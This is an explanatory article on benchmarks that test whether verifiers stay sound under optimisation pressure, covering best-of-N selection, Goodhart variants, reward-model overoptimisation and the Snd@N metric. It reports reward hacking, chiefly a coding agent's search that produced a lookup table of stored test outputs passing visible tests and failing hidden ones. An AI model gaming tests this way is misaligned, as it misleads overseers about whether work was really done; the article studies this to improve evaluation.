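# Benchmarks for soundness of reasoning under optimisation pressure: design and known pitfalls

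## Accuracy, soundness and optimisation pressure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Most reasoning benchmarks report accuracy, the share of problems that a system gets right. A newer group measures soundness under optimisation pressure, meaning whether answers that pass a check are still correct when a system makes many attempts, searches for high-scoring answers, or trains on the check itself. The distinction matters because an automatic check can catch nearly all ordinary mistakes and still miss a few unusual ones. These may rarely appear when a system makes one attempt per problem, but they have many more chances to get through when it makes hundreds and keeps any answer that passes.

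HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of 164 short Python problems, each with a few unit tests that compare a submitted function's output with the expected output. Problem 30 asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines output from CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model that made 200 attempts at each problem. One of its functions for Problem 30 selects the positive numbers but also cuts each one down to a whole number, so 0.5, 2 and 3.7 become 0, 2 and 3. HumanEval's tests for this problem contain only whole numbers, so the function passes all of them. It fails on HumanEval+, a later extension with many more tests, some of which use decimals. A programmer who sampled attempts until one passed HumanEval's tests could have accepted this faulty function.

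### Generators, verifiers and reference standards

The generator is the system that produces candidate answers, proofs or programs; here it is CodeGen-6B. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. It can be a set of unit tests, a program that checks formal proofs, another language model acting as judge, or a person. The verifier's score is the proxy score, a stand-in for the correctness that people want. Researchers check how good a stand-in it is by comparing it with a more trustworthy judgement, the reference standard, which papers often call "gold".

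Verifier and reference standard are roles, and the same set of tests can fill either one. Stroebl and colleagues treat HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the longer HumanEval+ tests as the reference standard. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) uses the original tests as the reference standard for evaluating language models that judge code without running it. A reference standard has to be better than the verifier but need not be perfect, and it cannot reveal mistakes that the two share. Stroebl and colleagues point out that using the original tests in both roles would have hidden all the errors they found.

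A generator is scored on how often it is right, and a verifier on whether the answers it accepts can be trusted, which depends partly on what the generator gives it. Stroebl and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is correct in 87% of its attempts at problems they class as easy and 13% of its attempts at hard ones. The unit tests, which serve as the verifier, accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These rates imply that about 96% of the accepted programs are correct on the easy problems and about 37% on the hard ones, even though the verifier's error rates are the same for both.

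### Soundness and completeness

The terms "sound" and "complete" come from logic. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is valid, and complete if it proves everything that is valid. Both properties are all-or-nothing, so a single invalid theorem makes a system unsound.

Computer scientists loosened the definitions in the 1980s to allow some error, with the theory of interactive proofs. In this theory, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. Completeness means that an honest prover has a high probability of convincing the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The verifier can reduce the probability of error by repeating the exchange with fresh random choices.

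Work on AI verifiers uses the terms "completeness" and "soundness" for a still weaker guarantee. Stroebl and colleagues define completeness as the probability that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and soundness as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Both are averages over the candidates that a particular generator produced. A soundness of 0.99 on one model's mistakes therefore does not guarantee the same rate on another model's, still less on candidates optimised to pass the verifier. Repeating the check does not help much either, because a fixed set of tests normally returns the same verdict on the same program.

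A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect candidates it accepts, which equals one minus soundness in this graded sense. Papers often write "false positive rate", which can mean either this rate or the share of accepted candidates that are incorrect. In the Llama example, the tests accept 25% of the wrong programs, while on the hard problems about 63% of the accepted programs are wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, estimates that extra tests and filtering reduced the false positive rate of its dataset from 62% to 4%.

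Incompleteness is common too. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the tests of CodeContests, a dataset of competition problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions. An audit of a benchmark for coding agents, reported in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), found 28 defects in the verifiers, of which 24 rejected good work and 2 admitted bad work. In all but one case, the auditors had at first blamed the model.

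For a system that can try again, however, accepting a wrong answer is the more serious error, even though it is rarer. If a verifier rejects a correct answer, the generator can usually produce another, but if it accepts a wrong one, the process stops and a larger budget won't reveal the mistake. Proof checkers, such as the one built into the language Lean, come closest to removing this error because a formal statement follows if the checker accepts its proof, though the statement may not match what its writer meant.

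Reddy and Karmakar therefore require more than soundness on average. They define a good verifier as one that is sound, takes little compute compared with generating an answer, and is robust under optimisation, so that a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. This robustness, which tests on ordinary candidates cannot establish, partly restores the requirement in interactive proofs that soundness hold whatever strategy the prover follows.

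### Three forms of pressure

Optimisation pressure is how much selection, search or training has gone into getting a high proxy score. It has three common forms.

The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-N: draw N candidates independently and submit the one the verifier scores highest. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the equivalent is to keep drawing until one passes. The generator doesn't change, and N measures the pressure. Drawing more candidates reliably raises coverage, the probability that at least one of them is correct, but the selection method still has to pick a correct one. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in success rate for any of their selection methods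 was from 40.50% to 41.41%. These models are old, but the example shows the difference between coverage and success at selecting a correct answer.

In search with feedback, the system scores a candidate with the verifier, revises it, scores the revision and builds further on whatever did well. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, in which a coding agent had to write a C compiler. The agent could see one set of tests, while the researchers held back another. The search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to a stored output, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it could only compare visible scores.

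In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Over many rounds, this can lead the model to outputs that it would almost never have produced at the start and that best-of-N could not easily reach. Developers often combine selection with training by sampling many solutions and training on the ones that pass, which puts the verifier's false acceptances into the training data.

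Counting candidates works as a measure of pressure for best-of-N but not for training. There researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and the model it started from, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)], over outputs y drawn from π.

The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 6 nats means that the trained model's outputs are on average (geometric mean) about 400 times more probable under the trained model than under the original.

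Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use KL divergence to measure optimisation in best-of-N selection, where it is given by log N − (N − 1)/N. That comes to about 6 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000, so each extra nat takes more samples than the last. Their verifiers were reward models, language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable effect. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding pressure, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing two stages of the same kind of training, but poor for comparing training with selection.

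### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The usual wording today is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The adage is hard to test, partly because it covers several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

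Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest score also selects for favourable error. When a judge model marks a hundred proofs with small random errors, the proof it ranks first tends to be one it has over-marked. If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, noise accounts on average for half of the top proof's lead over the mean score.

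In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer explanations are better. Heavy selection then produces explanations that are longer than any in its training data but no better as a result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. It considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

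Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. For example, careful solvers often write out a final check of their work, but rewarding these checks may produce more of them without producing more correct answers.

In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals acts on the measure. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests may store the expected outputs, as in the compiler case. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this variant in their 2022 experiments because they thought their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their results might not carry over to stronger models.

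Reward hacking is the usual name in AI for getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task. The lookup table is a clear example, but the rounding function from HumanEval is a doubtful one, since it looks like an ordinary programming mistake that the tests missed. Measurements of reward hacking tend not to separate exploits from such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues quantify it as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, a version of the hacking gap (proxy score minus reference score). They report that most of the large gaps come from programs whose features work individually but fail in combination, and that deliberate exploits are rare. The gap measures how much the proxy overstates the result, but finding the cause requires inspecting the outputs.

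The mechanisms also have different effects as optimisation pressure rises. If well-behaved regressional noise were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues instead saw it rise and then fall, a pattern known as over-optimisation, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a related distinction between a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors (the tail of its error distribution).

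An accuracy figure gives little information about that tail because it averages over ordinary candidates, usually one per problem. Two verifiers can agree on nearly all of those candidates but differ in how badly they misjudge the rare exceptions, which are the ones strong selection favours. The claim to be examined is therefore that a single accuracy figure, measured at one level of optimisation pressure, does not predict how a verifier will perform at another.

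## How selection multiplies a verifier's errors

When a verifier only accepts or rejects, three numbers determine what repeated sampling achieves on a problem: p, the probability that a single attempt is correct; t, the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt; and f, the false acceptance rate. An attempt is correct and passes with probability a = tp. An attempt passes, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

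Suppose the generator makes N independent attempts and the user submits one of those that pass, picked at random. At least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever one the user submits is correct with probability a/s, and this fraction does not depend on N. The probability of submitting a correct answer is therefore

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of generators. Submitting the first attempt that passes gives the same result. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

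On a hard problem with p = 0.02, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 gives a = 0.018 and s = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067. The verifier judges about 95% of attempts correctly, but the ceiling is 0.018/0.067, or about 27%. Wrong attempts are 49 times as common as correct ones, so the 5% of wrong attempts that pass outnumber the correct attempts that pass. On an easier problem with p = 0.2, the same verifier judges slightly fewer attempts correctly, about 94%, but the ceiling is about 82%.

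| Attempts (N) | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 89% | 75% |
| 100 | 87% | 27% | about 100% | 82% |
| No limit | 100% | 27% | 100% | 82% |

Bayes' theorem shows why. Before checking, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p, and passing multiplies them by t/f, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only about 0.37 to 1. Accepting every correct attempt (t = 1) would raise the ceiling on the hard problem from 27% to 29%. To reach 90%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

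A test with few samples would hardly show the weakness. With five attempts at the hard problem, the success rate is 7.9%, compared with 8.7% for an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. With 100 attempts, the rates are 27% and 84%.

Brown and colleagues point out that coverage keeps improving at large budgets because more samples turn up rare solutions to some problems with solve rates of 1% or less. These problems have the lowest ceilings, so the extra coverage helps least when the verifier is imperfect.

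Sampling can do net harm even while the share of correct submissions is still rising, because a wrong answer is often worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues include a penalty for wrong answers in their simulations, for cases such as code that passes its tests but has a subtle bug, and find that returns to sampling soon diminish and can turn negative. This happens even though attempts are independent, because easy problems tend to get a passing answer within a few attempts. Later attempts therefore go to hard problems, where a larger share of what passes is wrong. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, with the verifier above, and that each wrong submission cancels out a right one. The net score then peaks at about 0.18 with nine attempts per problem and falls to 0.09 by 100 attempts.

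The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, which near-duplicate answers would violate. It also requires separate error rates for each problem. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the public tests of CodeContests, most problems had no false acceptances and a minority had many, so one pooled rate would describe neither group well.

### When more judges lower precision

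Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so an answer that one wrongly accepts will often be accepted by the others. This limits how much a low ceiling can be raised by checking each answer several times and taking the majority verdict. The Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, assumes that judges err independently and that each is right more often than not.

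Iyengar models this by giving each answer a propensity to pass, which can be thought of as the share of judges that would accept it. A large enough jury passes every answer with a propensity above one half and fails every answer below that. A wrong answer that fools 75% of judges therefore passes a single check three times in four, but a large jury almost every time.

Whether this lowers precision depends on what the same vote does for correct answers. Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of k judges accepts a correct and a wrong answer. The precision ceiling is then

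pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k),

which depends on the judges only through the ratio of F_k to T_k. Moving from one judge to k lowers the ceiling if and only if F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1, meaning that the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct (p = 0.4). Of the wrong answers, 60% each fool three quarters of the judges and the other 40% each fool one judge in twenty, so a single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers and a very large jury accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, a jury accepts no more correct answers than a single judge does, and the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are correct) falls from 56% to 50%. If every correct answer instead convinces 60% of judges, a large jury accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the extra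 false acceptances.

Data from eight model judges show both tendencies. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase than for correct answers, which rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although its average across problems barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones, and the ceiling rose on 86% of questions. So it's worth measuring how much judges share their errors before adding more judges.

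### Precision at the top of the score range

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and best-of-N submits the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar shows that, as N grows, the success rate approaches the verifier's precision at the very top of its score range. This can be higher or lower than its precision over all the answers it would accept, so the ceiling a/s, which averages over everything that passes, no longer applies.

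Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the whole path from N = 1 to that limit. Rank a large pool of candidates by score and let Q(u) be the average true quality at quantile u, where u = 0 is the bottom of the ranking and u = 1 the top. The expected true quality of the best of N is

V_N = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The term N u^(N−1) is the weight that selection from N candidates puts on each part of the ranking. The weight is uniform when there is one candidate, but with 64 candidates nearly half of it falls on the top 1% of the ranking.

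For example, suppose a judge sorts answers into three grades. The lowest grade covers 60% of answers, of which 15% are correct. The middle grade covers 39%, of which 60% are correct. The top grade covers 1%, of which only 20% are correct, perhaps because the judge overrates some unusual style of wrong answer. A randomly chosen answer is correct 33% of the time. Best-of-N raises this to 56% at N = 8, but accuracy drops to 35% at N = 100 and approaches 20% as N grows, well below random choice.

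Gui and colleagues derive a general bound on how much such a fault can change best-of-N results. If two verifiers differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, as a share of the range of possible quality. For a fault in the top 0.1%, the bound is 1% at N = 10 and 63% at N = 1,000. They also prove that best-of-N results can get worse as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-ranked candidates are worse on average than lower-ranked ones.

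Selection depends only on how a verifier ranks the candidates, so improving its calibration may not improve selection. A correction that lowers all the high scores but keeps their order makes the scores better calibrated without changing which candidate is selected.

### The Gaussian model

Predicting the gain at a given N requires a model of how scores relate to quality. Reddy and Karmakar assume that true quality G and proxy score P follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True quality then splits into a part that the score captures and a part that it misses:

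G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is standard normal noise, independent of P. The selection rule uses only the values of P, so it has no effect on Z, which still averages zero for the winning candidate. Taking expectations gives

expected G of the winner = ρ × (expected maximum of N scores) ≈ ρ√(2 ln N).

For N = 100, the expected maximum is about 2.5. A perfect verifier therefore improves quality by 2.5 standard deviations, and one with ρ = 0.5 improves it by 1.25. Soundness-under-Pressure (Snd@N) is the true quality of the verifier's choice divided by that of the best candidate. In this model, it equals ρ for every N above 1.

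The weaker verifier can catch up by drawing more candidates. To match what a perfect verifier achieves with N, it needs a number N′ that satisfies ρ√(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N), which gives

N′ = N^(1/ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 4, so matching a perfect verifier's best of 16 would take 65,536 candidates.

That formula is correct only in the limit of large N, and it greatly overstates the number of candidates needed at practical values of N. When N is small, √(2 ln N) is a poor approximation to the expected maximum. At N = 4 it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03. The approximation is better at the larger N′, so the formula overstates the perfect verifier's result more than the weaker verifier's. Using exact values, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect verifier's best of 4, rather than the 256 the formula gives. In simulations by Reddy and Karmakar, the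 formula was 8 to 24 times too high for N between 4 and 16, while solving the equation with exact expected maxima was accurate to within 3.4%.

A larger problem is that real scores are seldom jointly normal with quality. In a test on synthetic programs, Reddy and Karmakar found that a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 had an Snd@N of only 0.32 at N = 4,096. A weak model judge of real code had a correlation of only 0.12 but an Snd@N of 0.74 at N = 32. Ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits the scores. This judge's scores were coarse and bunched near the top of the scale, which weakened the linear fit more than the ranking.

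Their fix uses a copula, which describes how the ranks of two quantities are related, separately from how each quantity is distributed. They estimate a correlation parameter from the ranks, keep the actual distribution of true quality, and simulate the selection. On 21 coding problems, this predicted the judge's Snd@32 with a median error of 0.04, compared with 0.79 using ordinary correlation. The error was larger on the synthetic programs, at about 0.14, because that verifier made systematic mistakes about particular program features that no such smooth relationship can represent.

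The repair predicts the size of the gain more accurately, but it still rules out a decline, as the original model does, because a Gaussian copula with a positive correlation implies that higher-ranked candidates are better on average all the way to the top.

### Scaling laws for reward models

Yet Gao and colleagues did see a decline in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the reference model's score.

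They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With the starting score set to zero, the reference score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each case. The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

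For best-of-N, d is close to √(ln N) when N is large, so the Gaussian model's prediction of ρ√(2 ln N) is a straight line in d, with α = ρ√2 and β = 0. A positive β measures the departure from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute this departure mostly to extremal Goodhart, and they attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart.

The researchers chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it still fit the data up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β. The size of the language model under optimisation mattered less than they expected, and models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Because the reference standard was itself a reward model, any errors it shared with the proxies went unmeasured.

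The rise and fall is better supported than the exact formulas. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference. The logarithmic formula fitted their results well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well.

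Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used in training the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The minimum arises because there are two limits. First, if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a system that stays within K nats of the original model can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. At most, they can be used to identify the best of those 2M answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log 2M).

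To test how the results depend on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they took the highest reference score achieved at any N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. This is strong evidence that returns to data are slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in M. It barely separates the two logarithmic forms, however, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit.

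Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M. In their theory, a larger K is wasteful but not necessarily harmful, provided the proxy makes the best possible estimate from the data. A trained reward model isn't guaranteed to do that, so the theory explains a plateau better than the 2022 decline.

### Slower climb, plateau and decline

The term "reward hacking" often covers all three outcomes, though they require different kinds of error. A score can also be inaccurate without causing any of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-N works exactly as well as it would with the true scores.

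Gui and colleagues analyse the case where the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and true quality has a maximum. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A candidate with an extremely high score may be a good answer with a large error in its favour, or a poor answer with a somewhat larger one. If errors are normally distributed, each extra unit of error is rarer than the last by a growing factor, so a good answer becomes the more likely explanation as the score rises. Selection therefore keeps improving quality towards its maximum, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier.

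A plateau results if each extra unit of error is rarer by a constant factor, as in the Laplace distribution. Suppose answers are worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, 20% are correct, and the error has a scale of 1. Even the highest score then multiplies the odds of correctness by at most e, about 2.7, so the winner's chance of being correct levels off at 40%. The precision ceiling for an accept/reject verifier is similarly a plateau, because passing multiplies the odds by t/f however many attempts are made.

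If extreme errors are more common still, as in heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. A poor answer needs a slightly larger error than a good one to reach that score, but the larger error is almost as likely. As N grows, best-of-N then improves at first but eventually falls back to the average quality of a random candidate. Training on a heavy-tailed reward can fail more badly, reaching very high proxy scores with no real improvement even under a KL penalty, which is known as catastrophic Goodhart. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, because the reward it can reach grows only as a power of log N.

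Selection can do worse than random choice only if the verifier's error depends on the quality of the answer. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed errors are enough to cause this if they vary most for the worst answers. The joint Gaussian model rules this out because it assumes the same spread of error at every level of quality.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the version with only right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-N as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Let correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The top incorrect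 score catches up at roughly

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

N* is a large-N approximation of the point where the two maxima meet, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. It is also extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. With a mean gap of 1 and σ_c = 1, N* is about 7 if σ_w = 1.5 but about 270,000 if σ_w = 1.2.

Developers often evaluate reward models by pairwise accuracy, the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. In the model of Yano and colleagues, a pairwise accuracy above one half implies only that two samples are better than one. As N grows, the outcome depends on the upper tails of the score distributions, which can favour correct or incorrect answers. A verifier that does worse with two samples than with one may therefore improve at larger N if its highest scores go to correct answers.

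It is less clear how often real verifiers meet the conditions for decline. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance, which they consider a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. Gui and colleagues compared the top eighth of ranked answers with the average in 65 combinations of reward model and task. The top eighth was worse in only six, all in code generation. These findings are compatible because, when the excess variance is modest, decline may begin only at sample sizes far beyond any realistic budget. Gui and colleagues' result is more direct evidence about decline, but it comes from pools of only 32 answers per prompt.

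Small pools can hide the eventual decline in quality. In simulations up to N = 512, Gui and colleagues saw clear declines for Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution looks almost normal, quality was still rising at 512, even though their theory implies that it must eventually fall back to the average. They therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates in the pool.

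## Scoring a verifier across rising pressure

The surest way to learn how a reward model behaves in training is to train a language model on it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but say it is prohibitively expensive. The outcome is also hard to attribute to the reward alone because, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, it depends on the training algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure too. Most benchmarks therefore report accuracy on a fixed set of answers. RewardBench, the most widely used, reports how often a reward model scores the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one.

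### How well accuracy predicts results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of accuracy on ten reward models that had the same base model but a different share of flipped preference labels in their training data. Each reward model in turn served as the reference standard, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy, then divided the language model's gain in reference score by the gain from optimising against the reference directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

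Proxies with similar accuracy could behave quite differently. With one model as the reference, quality barely fell under heavier selection, while with another it fell for nearly all the proxies. Which test pairs were most informative depended on the kind of pressure. Accuracy was most predictive of best-of-N results when the pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. It was most predictive of PPO results when they contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the generator towards answers near the top of the range.

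Later studies compare reward models of more varied origin. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the reward model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-16 results. The scores were much less predictive of results in the 17 PPO runs. Low scores roughly indicated poor results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 all did similarly well.

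In those PPO runs, whether the reward model shared a starting model with the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. All 17 runs started from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model, such as Llama Instruct, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then brought little or no improvement. Reward models trained on a different distribution of prompts from the one used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

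In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) also found a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in reference score. They trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, and the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Wen and colleagues may have found higher figures because their reward models were uniform, differing mainly in label noise.

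Shang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way training uses rewards. In a simplified setting with a single prompt and unrelated answers, training changes the logit of an answer y (its log-probability before normalisation) at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) its reward and V the current average reward. An answer whose reward is wrong but below average loses probability anyway, so the error usually does no harm. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer is common and the best answer rare, correct rewards can first concentrate the model on the mediocre answer and stall it there. A reward model that wrongly marks the mediocre answer down avoids the delay.

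Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers hardly affect training. But their proof requires these answers to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee is weak for the long runs that tend to expose rare faults. Their modified accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the generator's average. It usually predicts training results better than ordinary accuracy does, though its correlation with them also stays below 0.4.

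Another common statistic, the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores, can mislead because it pools answers to different prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a GPT-5 judge score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted. Most of the variation was between prompts, and predicting which prompts get good answers doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Selecting answers by the judge's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

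### Soundness-under-Pressure

A more direct measure is Snd@N, which applies the selection and divides the average reference score of the verifier's choice by that of the best of the same N candidates. If answers are either right or wrong, the numerator is the success rate of best-of-N and the denominator is coverage. A perfect verifier scores 1 at every N. The summary score is the area under the Snd@N curve with N on a logarithmic scale, which Reddy and Karmakar compute as the mean of Snd@N over N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

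A single pool of candidates is enough for the whole curve. The evaluator generates M candidates for a problem, scores each once with the verifier and once with the reference standard, and then repeatedly draws random subsets of each size N. There is also an exact formula for the average over all subsets. Rank the pool by the verifier's score, from 1 at the bottom to M at the top, and let G_i be the reference score of the candidate at rank i. The expected reference score of the verifier's choice is

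Σ G_i × C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N), summed over i,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that candidate i is the highest-ranked member of a random subset. Ranking the pool by the reference score instead gives the denominator of Snd@N.

If a verifier ranks a pool of four candidates in the order wrong, correct, correct, wrong, Snd@N is 1 for N = 1, 0.60 for N = 2, 0.25 for N = 3 and 0 for N = 4. At N = 4 the only subset is the whole pool, so the result for this problem depends only on the top-ranked candidate. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest N reported.

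The method is cheap. Reddy and Karmakar spent tens of dollars on about 35,000 model calls to evaluate two model judges on two coding benchmarks. But it works only for best-of-N, because search and training produce candidates that were not in the original pool.

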